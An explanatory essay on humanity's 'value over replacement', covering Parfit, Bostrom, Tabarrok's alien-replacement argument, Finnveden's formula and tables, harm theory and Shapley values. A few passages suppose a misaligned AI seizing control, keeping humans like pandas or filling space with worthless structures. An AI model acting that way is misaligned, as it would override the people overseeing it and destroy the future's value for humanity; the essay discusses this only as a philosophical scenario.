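# Humanity's value over replacement: how much our survival matters if others would take our place

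## Where the question comes from

Humanity's value over replacement is the value of the world with humanity minus the expected value of the world without humanity. It gives us a way to approach the question of how bad it would be if humans died out and someone else took our place.

How much our survival matters depends on what would happen to the planets and stars that our descendants might have settled. If they stayed empty forever, nearly all the good our descendants could have done there over billions of years would be lost. If another species, a civilization from another star or a population of AI systems settled them and lived just as well, far less would be lost in the long run. The deaths of the people alive at the time would be just as terrible in either case. But many philosophers who call extinction uniquely bad are thinking mostly of the lost future, and a replacement might make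 up for that loss.

### A statistic from baseball

The phrase comes from baseball. The analyst Keith Woolner developed a statistic named Value Over Replacement Player (VORP) in 1995, according to Baseball-Reference's *WAR Comparison Chart*. It measures how many more runs a player adds than a substitute the team could pick up cheaply, such as a minor leaguer or someone another club has let go. Sports Illustrated's *What's His VORP?* (2004) gives the example of Barry Bonds, then the San Francisco Giants' left fielder, who by Woolner's measure was worth 114.6 more runs to the team in 2003 than such a substitute.

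The figure can also fall below zero. Baseball Prospectus' *Prospectus Toolbox* puts the Pittsburgh pitcher Steve Blass at −48.3 runs for 1973, so his team would have done better that year with a readily available replacement.

Baseball-Reference's *WAR Explained* compares a player with a cheap substitute instead of the average player because average players are fairly rare and can cost a lot, and because the player who steps in when a star gets hurt is usually much worse than average. The useful comparison is with whoever would actually take the field. Similarly, an empty universe is the right baseline for humanity (the world without us that we use for the comparison) only if the universe would stay empty. The analogy is limited because baseball analysts can estimate what a substitute can do from decades of records, while nobody has observed even one civilization from beyond Earth.

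### Why extinction seems so much worse than other disasters

The argument that replacement threatens owes its best-known form to the British philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asked readers to compare three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Nobody disputes that a war that kills 99% of people is worse than peace, or that a war that kills everyone is worse still. Parfit asked which of these two steps is bigger, and he expected most people to pick the first. Counting deaths alone, they would be right. With a population of eight billion, the first step kills 7.92 billion people and the second kills another 80 million. Parfit nevertheless thought the second step "very much greater". The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand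 years ago. If the survivors of a terrible war carry on, nearly all of civilized history may still lie ahead of them, whereas killing everyone would end it. Parfit wrote that if this whole possible history were a single day, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second.

Psychologists have since asked the public to make the comparison. Warren (2019), in *We're not great at thinking about the long-term consequences of catastrophes*, reports on their work and says that relying on gut feeling keeps people from thinking about the long term.

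Why does the last 1% matter so much? Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity goes on, many of them horribly and too soon, but others will survive them. One common explanation of why this matters is that so many flourishing lives could still follow. This fits most naturally with the total view, on which an outcome is as good as the sum of the welfare in it. On that view, more happy lives make a better world, so we have very strong reason to protect a future that could hold vastly more of them than the past has. Parfit observed that someone who cares little about sums of happiness but prizes the sciences, the arts and progress toward a just society could reach the same verdict, because the greatest achievements of these kinds would come in future centuries.

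In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, extended the argument beyond Earth and estimated how many lives were at stake. He put the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, at roughly 10¹³. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. If each life lasted about a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would forgo more than ten trillion lives, by this cautious estimate. If minds could run on computers powered by the stars, the figure would rise to about 10²⁹ lives per second.

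Bostrom concludes from this that safety matters far more than speed, though he admits that the argument at first looks like a case for developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, but nothing we do is likely to change the date of settlement by more than years or decades. If we never settle them, we lose everything that settlement could have brought. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting the risk of failure by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Bostrom therefore advises utilitarians who want to maximize total well-being to minimize existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of the value the future could hold.

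The second half of that definition covers catastrophes that humans survive. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research group Forethought, gives the example of a misaligned superintelligent AI that takes control, creates a future of almost no value and keeps *Homo sapiens* alive much as we keep giant pandas. Bostrom's own wording is also broader than the human species, since it refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life".

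Bostrom also notes that the Virgo Supercluster is only a small part of what a civilization could settle. The outer limit is the reachable universe, the region that probes launched from Earth could ever get to. Because the universe is expanding, galaxies beyond a certain distance recede too quickly for even a probe traveling at nearly the speed of light to catch up with them.

### The premise that nobody else would come

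Parfit's argument and Bostrom's both depend on the future being empty, or at least much poorer, without us. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit writes that, for utilitarians, destroying mankind would be such a great crime because it would vastly reduce the possible sum of happiness. It would do so only if nobody else supplied that happiness instead. Bostrom's essay opens with an image of suns "heating empty rooms", and in his calculations he counts every star that our descendants fail to reach as one that no one will ever use.

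Bostrom did see part of the difficulty. He writes in a footnote that the larger the region we consider, the less certain we can be that no other civilization will have colonized significant parts of it before we could arrive. This affects how much would be left for us if we survived. He doesn't discuss there what would happen to that remaining part if we died out. A civilization that would have reached a given star after us might still get there eventually.

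Late in life, Parfit (2017) came closer to stating the premise, writing in *On What Matters* that if we are the only rational beings in the universe, "it matters even more whether we shall have descendants or successors". He thought some recent evidence suggested that we are. The words "even more" imply that our survival would matter less if there were other rational beings, but Parfit did not suggest that it would stop mattering. He also did not insist on descendants of our own species, since he included "successors".

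Others had drawn the connection to Bostrom directly. Peter (2007), in *Astronomical Waste*, a post on the Bayesian Investor Blog that borrows Bostrom's title, remarked that Bostrom's conclusion would be invalid if intelligent life very probably occupies most of the universe already. Peter knew of no plausible argument for a probability that high and did not pursue the point.

### An older belief in replacement

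For much of Western history, people usually assumed that humanity would return if it died out, or that it had equals elsewhere, so nothing important could disappear for good. Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas, traces this belief and its collapse in the book *X-Risk*. In *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, a timeline adapted from the book, Moynihan (2020) calls the attitude of the 17th and 18th centuries "cosmic nonchalance".

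It rested on what historians call the principle of plenitude. In 80,000 Hours' interview *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities*, Moynihan explains this as the belief that whatever can happen will happen, and in a stronger form that it will happen again and again. If the principle holds, humans will return if they vanish, because they are possible, and there are probably people on other worlds already. The Roman poet Lucretius believed that no kind of creature dies out for good and that other parts of the universe have peoples of their own.

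Some thinkers believed that humans would reappear on Earth after dying out. At a dinner party in the 1760s, someone asked the philosopher Denis Diderot whether humans would go extinct, according to Moynihan's *The end of the world* in The Conversation. Diderot said yes, but that after several million years the "biped animal who carries the name man" would inevitably evolve again. Decades earlier, Robert Hooke and Edmond Halley had both proposed that natural catastrophes had wiped out whole populations of living things. Both supposed that humanity had reappeared after each disaster, as Moynihan describes in a post on the history of geology.

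The English astronomer Thomas Wright suggested in *An original theory or new hypothesis of the universe* (1750) that the end of a world like ours might mean no more to its creator than a common accident does to us. He added that such doomsdays might be as frequent in the universe as births and deaths are on Earth. Wright even found something "cheerful" in the thought, in a passage that Ptak reproduces.

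This confidence faded slowly. In the 1770s Baron d'Holbach, a French materialist, wrote that our species would disappear irreversibly if the Earth were destroyed, and mocked the conjecture that beings like us live on other planets. Geologists found that the Earth had existed long before humans, and fossils showed that many species had died out and never returned. Still, the geologist Charles Lyell, who conceded in private notebooks of the late 1850s that extinction must apply to humans as well as to other animals, remained sure that "more intellectual beings" would take our place. Historians disagree about when the decisive break came. Moynihan dates the emergence of the idea of human extinction to the 18th century, while a history in Salon (2023) dates the first of four ruptures to the middle of the 19th.

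The old belief rested on a conviction about how nature must be arranged, with hardly any observation behind it, and it deserved to be abandoned. But its claim that losing us would matter less if others would fill the gap does not depend on plenitude. Whether others would fill the gap can be a question for astronomy and biology.

### Tabarrok's argument

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes the blog *Maximum Progress*, returns to the conditional to argue against Parfit and Bostrom's line of thought in *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?* (2022). Tabarrok begins by imagining that a graduate student, using the James Webb Space Telescope to study a planet of the nearest star, sees that the planet's night side is lit up. Tabarrok then asks what she should now think about the risk of human extinction. The argument rests on three assumptions.

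The first is the discovery of strong evidence of intelligent life on a nearby planet. Finding it so close would suggest that civilizations are common, and Tabarrok infers that our galaxy probably contains billions of them.

The next assumption is that future value counts for no less than present value. Tabarrok defends it by asking whether Cleopatra should have eaten an ice cream that would cause a million deaths today. Even a discount rate of 1% a year would make that look acceptable, because a million deaths two thousand years away would count for less than a hundredth of one death now.

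The last assumption is that many kinds of beings are moral patients, meaning that their welfare or interests matter morally for their own sake. Tabarrok associates this wide moral circle with the philosopher Peter Singer, a prominent defender of the moral claims of animals. Tabarrok argues that if cows and octopuses qualify, it is hard to find a principled reason to exclude an advanced alien species.

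The usual argument for the importance of human survival works if there are no aliens. Future lives count fully, and humanity may last a very long time or come to support far more value than it does now. Most of the moral value in the universe therefore lies in futures where humanity survives and flourishes, and anything that prevents those futures is an extraordinary loss. Tabarrok objects to the inference that because humanity could have a vast future, most of the value there could ever be depends on humanity having it. The inference fails if a second species could settle the galaxy. If we destroyed ourselves, "another civilization will fill the vacuum", and if we survived and spread, most of what we gained would otherwise have gone to whoever might have taken our place. Tabarrok concludes that humanity's "value-over-replacement" then "goes way down".

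If aliens would fill the long future anyway, then among Parfit's three outcomes, a war that kills everyone is not much worse than a war that kills 99%. The larger difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%, because that step kills the most people now. Tabarrok concludes that preventing extinction would lose its special priority and that riskier strategies with a higher expected payoff would become easier to justify.

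This argument involves two separate ideas. One is that humanity would be a tiny share of all the value in a crowded universe, and the other is that someone else would use what we left behind. On the total view, only the second makes our extinction less bad. If no one took our place, a billion thriving civilizations elsewhere would not make the loss any smaller, just as a city's fire is no smaller a disaster because the world has many other cities. The argument therefore depends on whether anyone would replace us and who they would be.

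No telescope has found the lights, but Tabarrok thinks weaker evidence could support much the same conclusion. Even single-celled life on a nearby planet should raise our estimate of how often intelligence arises. If we died out, another primate or the octopus might take our place on Earth, and a wait of ten million years would hardly matter on the timescales involved. Tabarrok also cites the economist Robin Hanson, who argues from how early we appeared that fast-expanding civilizations will soon fill much of the universe. Still, Tabarrok grants that the present lack of evidence makes it fair to assume intelligent life is very rare, and the post's last heading is "Big If True".

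## How value over replacement is calculated

Tabarrok argues that humanity's value over replacement would be much lower if aliens could take our place, but doesn't calculate how much lower. That requires putting numbers into the subtraction that defines it, using an average of the possible worlds without us, weighted by probability. Brauner and Grosse-Holz apply the same subtraction to extinction in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. In their simplified account, preventing extinction is worth the expected value of humans settling space minus the expected value of whatever follows if humans die out.

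Parfit and Bostrom in effect set that last term at or near zero. Brauner and Grosse-Holz instead set it to the chance that another civilization eventually settles space, multiplied by the value of its doing so. They suggest lowering this chance if a late start would leave that civilization with less space.

### The formula

Lukas Finnveden (2019), in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, gives a compact version. Most of the post concerns how common civilizations are, but near the end Finnveden writes the expected value of our far future as

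*sp(v − qa)*

where

- *s* is the amount of space our descendants would hold if we survive,
- *p* is the chance that life from Earth survives long enough to hold it,
- *v* is the value of our descendants having one unit of space,
- *a* is the value of another civilization having one unit of space, and
- *q* is the displaced share, the fraction of *s* that others would have held in our absence.

Suppose our descendants would settle 100 galaxies and produce one unit of good in each. If we weren't there, others would eventually settle 64 of those galaxies and produce half a unit in each. The 100 galaxies are then worth 100 with us and 32 without us, so our value over replacement is 68. Whatever happens outside those galaxies is the same in both cases, so it cancels out.

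If we survive, which has probability *p*, the region is worth *sv*. Otherwise it is worth *sqa*. Its expected value is therefore *sqa* + *sp(v − qa)*. Others would provide *sqa* even if we had no chance of surviving, so subtracting it leaves Finnveden's expression. If *p* is 0.8, the 68 units in the example become 54.4.

The displaced share of 0.64, used here as an illustration, is Finnveden's central estimate from a simulation of civilizations spreading through the universe. Under different assumptions, the estimate ranged from roughly 0.5 to 0.8.

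To make the product larger, we can raise *p*, for instance by preventing nuclear war or engineered pandemics, or raise *v*, so that our descendants do more good with what they hold. Finnveden counts AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals we want them to) as a way to raise *v*, because an AI system with bad goals would probably settle space too.

Raising *p* is worth *s(v − qa)* per unit, and raising *v* is worth *sp* per unit. The displaced share affects only the value of raising *p*. If our descendants take a galaxy, others lose it no matter how well our descendants use it, so the full value of any improvement in that use counts.

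In the example, raising our chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 0.68 units, but it would be worth a full unit if the galaxies would otherwise stay empty. A 1% improvement in what our descendants do with each galaxy is worth 0.8 units in both cases. So if the two were equally hard to achieve, we should choose the improvement in the example, but survival if the galaxies would otherwise stay empty.

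Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) similarly multiplies the chance that we avoid a near-total loss of value this century by how good the future would be if we did. It defines value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe, so the definition already includes the comparison with a world without us.

### How much of the value remains

If *v* is positive, we can divide *s(v − qa)* by *sv*, the value of our survival if nobody else ever took our place. The result, 1 − *q(a/v)*, is the share of that value that remains once we allow for replacement.

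With *q* at 0.64, if replacements would do as much good per galaxy as we would, our survival is worth 36% of what it would be in an empty universe. If they would do half as much good, it is worth 68%, which Finnveden rounds to about 70%. If they would do as much harm as we would do good, it is worth 164%, because for every hundred galaxies we filled with good lives, we would also keep replacements out of 64.

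The table shows the value of our survival as a percentage of its value in an otherwise empty universe, for different displaced shares and different values of *a/v*.

| Displaced share (*q*) | *a/v* = −1 | *a/v* = 0 | *a/v* = 0.5 | *a/v* = 1 | *a/v* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 130% | 100% | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| 0.50 | 150% | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.64 | 164% | 100% | 68% | 36% | 4% |
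| 0.80 | 180% | 100% | 60% | 20% | −20% |
| 1.00 | 200% | 100% | 50% | 0% | −50% |

The value is zero when *v* = *qa* and negative when *v* is less than *qa*. If *v* is positive, the value is zero when *a/v* = 1/*q*. With a displaced share of 0.64, our survival would stop mattering in the long run if the others did 1.56 times as much good per galaxy as we would. If they did more than that, our expansion would make the universe worse, even though our descendants would live good lives, because we would be keeping out others who would do more good.

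Suppose, though, that the others are no better than we are. Then neither *q* nor *a/v* is greater than 1, so their product can't be larger than the smaller of the two. If others would take 64% of our space, at least 36% of the value remains. If they would do half as much good with it, at least half remains, even if they would take all of it. For the value to be close to zero, *q* and *a/v* must both be close to 1.

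Maxime Riché (2025), in *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI*, assumes much more replacement than Finnveden does, but still finds that a sizable share of the value would be lost without us. Riché estimates that other civilizations would recover at least 84% of the resources we would have used, and assumes that they would create 90% as much value with them. Multiplying the two gives about 0.75, so about a quarter of the value would be lost. Riché's best guess for how much value they would create with the same resources is slightly higher, between 95% and 99% of what we would. Even at 99%, about 17% of the value would be lost.

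Riché acknowledges that these numbers are speculative. The post's 80% range for how much good the others would do per unit of resources is from a quarter to twice as much as we would do. If they recovered 84% of the resources, our survival would keep 79% of its value at the bottom of that range, but its value would be −68% at the top. With that share recovered, whether our survival has positive or negative value therefore depends on how much good the replacements would do.

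### If our own future would be bad

*v* may be negative for people who expect the future to contain more suffering than happiness, or who care much more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness. In that case, our expansion is bad if nobody else would come, but we might do some good by getting there first if others would come and do worse.

Our expansion is good on balance if others would do more than 1/*q* times as much harm per galaxy as we would. Finnveden gives this threshold as 1.4, which is consistent with the rounded displaced share of about 0.7 in the post's abstract. With a share of 0.64, the threshold is about 1.56.

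Brauner and Grosse-Holz count the good and the harm that a civilization does separately, which helps show what it takes to cross this line. Suppose our descendants would create one unit of good and two of harm in each galaxy, so *v* is −1. Another civilization with less concern for others might create half a unit of good and two and a half of harm, so *a* is −2. With *q* at 0.64, *v − qa* is +0.28, and a pessimist should want us to expand. But if that civilization were also so strange that it created only half as much of both the good and the harm that matter to us, *a* would be −1 and the result −0.36, and a pessimist should still prefer that we not expand.

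Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that considering replacement should make pessimists see preventing extinction as less bad. This is right whenever *a* is negative. Whether pessimists should go as far as welcoming our survival depends on the threshold.

Value over replacement can also be negative when *v* is zero. Forethought considers an AI system that takes over the Earth and fills space with worthless structures. In an otherwise empty universe, this would waste our opportunity but do no further long-run harm. If aliens would have put some of the space to good use, the AI's expansion also prevents that good. In the example of 100 galaxies, if the aliens would have done one unit of good in each of the 64 they could have had, the AI's value over replacement is −64.

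### Where the arithmetic can go wrong

Finnveden assumes that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. Forethought instead assumes that we and the aliens evenly split any resources that each would have used without the other. If the aliens would have used a fraction *A* of our resources in our absence, Forethought subtracts *fA*/2 from *f*, the value our future would have had without aliens.

Forethought's expression subtracts too little. Suppose we would use 100 galaxies if there were no aliens, and aliens would use 60 of those if we didn't exist. If we split those 60 evenly, we get 70 galaxies and the aliens get 30. All 100 are then in use, compared with 60 without us, so we add 40 galaxies' worth of value if both civilizations use them equally well. The expression gives 70 because it subtracts the 30 galaxies the aliens lose to us but not the 30 we lose to them.

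Finnveden's formula gives 40 when applied to the space we actually get. We hold 70 galaxies, and aliens would otherwise have held 30 of them, so *q* is 30/70, or about 0.43. A crowded universe therefore reduces our value over replacement both because it leaves us less space and because others would have used a larger share of the space we get.

An average of the displaced share, *q*, should weight each scenario by its probability times the space we would get in it. Suppose there is an even chance that the universe is otherwise empty, in which case we would get 100 galaxies, and an even chance that it is crowded, in which case we would get five, all of which others would have filled without us. Assume everyone does equally well with a galaxy. Our expected value over replacement is then half of 100, or 50. Multiplying the average space, 52.5 galaxies, by the simple average of the shares not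 displaced, 0.5, would give only about 26. That is too low because it gives both scenarios the same weight in *q*, when nearly all the space we might hold is in the empty one. Weighted by space, the displaced share is under 5%. Finnveden's 0.64 is already weighted this way, since it is a share of all the space we would get in expectation.

The formula also treats value as proportional to space. As Finnveden notes, it won't work for someone who cares more about humanity going from zero galaxies to 1,000 than from 1,000 to 3,000. Suppose a civilization's value grows with the square root of the number of galaxies it holds, and that we and a neighbor would hold 1,000 each. Without us, the neighbor would take over 640 of ours, but they would add little to the value it already had. Losing us would reduce total value by 72% as much as it would in an empty universe, twice the 36% that Finnveden's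 formula gives. If value instead grew with the square root of the total number of settled galaxies, the figure would be only 13%. So diminishing returns can make us harder or easier to replace, depending on whether they apply to each civilization separately or to the universe as a whole.

### What no replacement restores

Finnveden's formula covers the far future and leaves out two losses that would remain even if replacements eventually took every galaxy and used it as well as we would have. One is the loss to the people alive when humanity dies out. The other is the loss of everything that would have happened between our extinction and the replacements' arrival.

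Parfit's comparison of the two wars, which Tabarrok reverses, can depend on the length of that interval. Tabarrok dismisses a ten-million-year wait for another species on Earth. Suppose eight billion people would otherwise have lived here throughout that time, each for a century. That is 800 trillion lives, against the 7.92 billion lost in the war that kills 99%. If we count every life equally, losing the 800 trillion would be about 100,000 times worse than the first step, from peace to the smaller war, even though ten million years may be short next to the life of a galaxy.

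On the same assumptions, the first step is larger only if the replacements arrive within about a century plus roughly the time the survivors of the smaller war would have needed to rebuild. Neighbors at the nearest star could perhaps arrive that soon if they were ready to leave at once, but a new intelligent species could not evolve in that time.

William Kiely raised a related objection in a comment on Tabarrok's post. Kiely accepted that expanding aliens might leave us much less of the universe, but still thought that going from 99% of people dying to everyone dying was a much bigger loss than going from none to 99%. Kiely argued that once AI can do what people can do, humanity could soon create far more value in our own solar system than we now create on Earth each year. Extinction would then be an enormous loss even if we never settled another star. This objection holds only if the solar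 system would stay unused for a while after we are gone, since aliens who moved in right away could create the same value here. But the more value a civilization could create in one solar system, the more is lost in each century it stays unused.

In *What Is At Stake?*, Robin Hanson expects expanding civilizations to fill the universe within a billion years, and concludes that not all future value is in our hands. He thinks two things still are, and one is what our descendants experience before they meet aliens. He estimates that this meeting is roughly a billion years away, give or take a factor of ten. If the population stayed at today's size and remained on Earth, a billion years would hold 80 quadrillion lives of a century each. If we died out and no other species on Earth took over, nobody would live those lives in our place. Aliens would probably reach Earth even later than they would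 have met our descendants, because our descendants would have been traveling toward them.

The other is our influence on the mix of civilizations after they meet. Hanson expects the distant future to be full of creatures who find their lives worth living whether or not we survive. But we might change how they live, if some of the hundreds of civilizations we could eventually meet find something in ours worth copying, or if we force it on them. Finnveden's formula leaves this out because it treats what others do with their own space as given. Finnveden discusses it separately, with the example of a neighbor that experiments on minds without caring whether they suffer. We might pay that neighbor to use some future equivalent of anesthesia, or we might end up at war with it, so our influence could be good or bad.

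Hanson thinks we can "relax a bit", since what depends on us is just "an astronomical amount" of the universe's future value. Even a very large percentage loss can leave a huge amount. If replacement took away 99.9% of the value of our settling the Virgo Supercluster, Bostrom's 10²³ people at a time would shrink to the equivalent of 10²⁰, still more than ten billion times the number alive today. For this kind of reason, Finnveden doubts that displacing aliens would change anyone's mind about whether to focus on the long term. Estimates of how much the future could hold already differ by tens of orders of magnitude, so dividing them by three makes little difference.

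It can matter to someone who already cares about the long term and has to choose what to work on. As Charlie Guthmann pointed out in reply to Kiely, the alternative to preventing extinction is working on something else, such as reducing the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. If the two are close in value, even a modest fall in the value of preventing extinction could reverse their order. Guthmann thought the fall might be tenfold or more, depending on how common expanding civilizations are. A fall that large requires *q* times *a/v* to be at least 0.9. If replacements are as good as we are, Finnveden's displaced share gives 0.64, or a fall of a little less than threefold. Riché's estimates give a fourfold fall.

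## Choosing the world to compare with

"The world without humanity" could mean several worlds. Humans might never have evolved, they might die out this century, or their descendants might settle a hundred galaxies and die out billions of years from now. Finnveden's formula is only about the world in which we die out before settling space.

### Never existing, dying out now and dying out later

Whether it was good that humans evolved depends on how the actual world compares with one in which they never did. That comparison covers all of human history so far, including the lives of the roughly hundred billion people ever born, the animals they farmed and the species they wiped out. It may also change who would take our place, since Neanderthals might still be around if *Homo sapiens* had never evolved.

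When a government decides whether to spend money on preventing pandemics, the past is the same whatever it chooses, so the past doesn't affect which option is better. Suppose humans have done five units of good so far, but from now on would do two units less than their replacements. If the replacements would have been the same either way, it was good by three units that humans evolved, but their survival from here on would make the world two units worse. Conversely, someone who thinks human history has been a disaster on balance may still have strong reasons to want humans to survive.

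To judge the value of reducing extinction risk today, we need to compare surviving with dying out in the near future. What remains after we die out depends on what kills us. A virus that infects only humans would leave the other apes alive, while an asteroid big enough to kill every human would probably kill them too. A hostile AI system might settle space itself. The value of the world without us is an average over these possibilities, but someone working on a single risk should compare survival with the world that disaster would leave behind.

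The comparison with dying out after settling space matters for our descendants, who might have to decide how much to spend on protecting what they have. In the earlier example, others would take 64 of our 100 galaxies if we died out now. Suppose instead that our descendants held all 100 for several billion years and then died out. By then the expansion of the universe would have carried some of those galaxies out of everyone else's reach, so perhaps others could take only 30. Our descendants would be harder to replace than we are and would have more reason to guard against extinction, but that doesn't tell us how much to spend on avoiding extinction this century.

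### When a substitute is ready

Even with the right baseline, the subtraction can give a strange result. Suppose either of two civilizations, ours or another, could fill a region of space with 100 units of good. If one died out, the other would fill it, so each civilization's value over replacement, or counterfactual value, is zero for this region. Yet if both died out, the world would lose 100 units.

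Philosophers have met the same problem in trying to define harm. On the most common definition, an event harms someone if and only if that person would have been better off without it. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Plural harm*, test this definition with a case in which two people independently shoot Z at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed Z, so Z would have been no better off without just one of them, and by this definition neither shot harmed Z.

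The case comes from "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit also describes a case in which a victim drinks poison supplied by X, but Y kills the victim painlessly before the poison can work. This is preemption, in which one cause acts before another that would have had much the same result. The two civilizations are also an example of preemption, because whichever fills the region first prevents the other from filling it.

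One reply is to accept that the value is zero. Suppose I can save either J's life or K's arm, and I know that someone else will save J if I don't. Parfit says I should save K's arm. We would normally say that saving J's life benefits J, but that benefit should count for nothing in my choice because J would have received it anyway. I should compare the total benefits minus losses that would follow each act, even if other people's acts are also among the causes.

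That settles what to do about J and K, but it seems to excuse the two shooters. Parfit therefore added that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. The group responsible is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which excludes bystanders. If X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, the victim would have lived, but the same is true if only X and Y had. Similarly, we could say that the two civilizations are worth 100 together, although each alone is worth nothing.

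There can be more than one smallest group. Suppose it takes four people standing on a platform to raise a lift and save a hundred miners, and five people stand on it. None of them makes a difference alone, but the miners would die if any two stepped off, so each of the ten possible pairs is a smallest group. For someone deciding whether to join such an effort, Parfit proposed the simpler rule that a person who believes the group is already large enough has no moral reason to join.

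Parfit gave up the appeal to groups four years later. In an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote "I now believe that the mistake was mine" and argued that we never need to appeal to what people do together. We can judge each act on its own by what the agent had reason to expect. If neither shooter knew about the other, each had reason to believe that he would shorten a life, and that is enough to make each of them guilty, even though neither shot made a difference.

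This second reply works better for humanity, because nobody knows whether another civilization would take our place. Even if one were 99.9% likely to fill the region as well as we would, our expected counterfactual value would still be 0.1 units. Parfit counts ignoring small chances when the stakes are high among the five mistakes. For example, a nuclear engineer shouldn't ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people.

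Others have tried to rescue the idea of group harm, but Carlson and colleagues argue that the best-known attempts fail. In one of their examples, Z takes two painkillers for a terrible headache. One pill would have cured it, and taking both also causes heartburn. If Z takes one pill, adding the other makes Z worse off, but Z is still better off with both than with neither. The accounts they criticize imply that the two pills together both harm and benefit Z overall, which makes no sense.

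Civilizations could be like the pills. Suppose either of two civilizations could create 100 units of value alone, but they would fight if both survived, leaving the region worth only 60. Losing either one would then improve the outcome by 40 units, while losing both would make it worse by 60. This method may be useless as a definition of harm, but it is a consistent guide to choice, because the two figures measure different losses and we only have to know which loss our decision would affect.

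One alternative is a historical baseline, which compares how things are after an event with how they were before it. *What it means for an event to harm* defends an account that uses this baseline, on which an event harms people by causing them to be worse off. For extinction, this baseline would miss most of what worried Parfit and Bostrom, because the galaxies our descendants might have settled were also empty the day before extinction.

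It helps more to say what we are comparing humanity with. Northcott (2021), in *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation*, defends a simple counterfactual theory of causation, provided it is understood contrastively. Having humans in the region *rather than the other civilization* adds nothing, but having them there *rather than nobody* adds 100. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, forthcoming in *Noûs*, similarly proposes revising the usual definition of harm to put the relevant alternatives in the foreground. For a decision about extinction, the relevant alternative is whatever would actually follow, so if the other civilization is certain to come, humanity's survival still adds zero.

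There may also be no fact about what would happen without us. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, argue that if physical processes involve chance, as our best theories suggest, then on the standard approach to counterfactuals the value of any event for a person is extremely indeterminate, anywhere from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. Adam Wingårdh goes further in a *Synthese* paper, summarized in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026). He argues that in most ordinary cases of harm it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off otherwise. This isn't a serious problem for value over replacement, because it uses an expected value and doesn't need one definite world without us. We can give an outcome a 30% chance without supposing that there is a hidden fact about whether it would have happened,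 though finding the right probabilities is still hard.

### The doctor whose post would be filled anyway

The same problem comes up when people choose careers. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations saves fewer than 100 lives if the hospital would otherwise have hired another surgeon, because most of those patients would have lived anyway. According to jefftk in *Replaceability*, the question to ask is how much more good you would do than the person you would replace.

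80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, made this argument prominent but sometimes oversimplified it, suggesting that the direct impact of taking a job is typically close to zero. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) apologizes for that message, which may have put people off valuable jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours itself. The argument shows only that a job's true impact is smaller than it looks, and the true impact can still be large.

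The near-zero figure is wrong for several reasons. The post might stay empty, because employers often can't find anyone else suitable at the same salary. The person who gets an offer is usually the best candidate, sometimes by a wide margin. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* also points out that one of the applicants who didn't get the job may take another that would otherwise have gone unfilled.

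Suppose the surgeon would save 100 people and the runner-up would save 90 in the same post. Counting only the people saved in that post, the surgeon adds ten. But if the runner-up instead goes to a short-staffed hospital and saves 60 people who would have died, then by taking the post the surgeon adds 70 (100 + 60 − 90).

The empty post and the better candidate both have counterparts among civilizations. Perhaps nobody would come, or perhaps those who came would do less good than we would. The runner-up's other job has a counterpart too, since aliens who couldn't have our galaxies might send their probes somewhere else. In the earlier example, our value over replacement is 36 if aliens would use galaxies as well as we would. It would then rise to 56 if they also responded to being kept out by settling 20 other galaxies that would otherwise have stayed empty.

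Probably little of this would happen, though. Unlike a runner-up, who can work at only one hospital, a civilization that can copy its own probes can send them everywhere at once. Its limits are distance and time, so it would probably have settled those 20 galaxies anyway. Correcting this mistake can change a career decision a great deal, but it probably changes our estimate of the value of our survival only slightly.

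80,000 Hours also warns against using replaceability to excuse harm. If a hitman is about to shoot someone, it's still wrong to shoot that person first, at least under most moral theories that don't judge acts only by their results. By the same reasoning, a government that let its people die because aliens would eventually live on their planet would do a great wrong, whatever the long-run outcome.

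### Sharing the credit

If two civilizations could each produce 100 units and one of them does, it seems odd that neither gets any credit. The Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory, avoids this. To calculate it, we imagine the participants arriving one at a time, work out how much each adds on arrival, and average the result over every possible order.

The two civilizations can arrive in only two orders. We add 100 if we arrive first and nothing if we arrive second, because the region is then already full. The average is 50 for each civilization.

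In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) recommends measuring impact by Shapley value instead of by counterfactual subtraction. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently at about the same time, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, but each has a Shapley value of half the total. The method always divides the whole total among the participants, gives equal shares to those who are interchangeable, and gives nothing to anyone who would never make a difference. It is the only method that has these properties and also makes shares in separate projects add up.

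Sempere also applies the Shapley value to hiring. Suppose an employer has a job worth 100 units and three equally good applicants who would otherwise be idle. Each applicant's counterfactual impact is zero, because either of the others could do the job. The employer adds nothing if it arrives before all the applicants, which happens in a quarter of the possible orders, and 100 otherwise, so its Shapley value is 75 and each applicant's is 8.33. With *n* applicants, the employer gets *n*/(*n* + 1) of the value. Sempere guesses (*n* − 1)/*n*, which doesn't fit the three-applicant case, and gives the figures for six applicants as those for seven.

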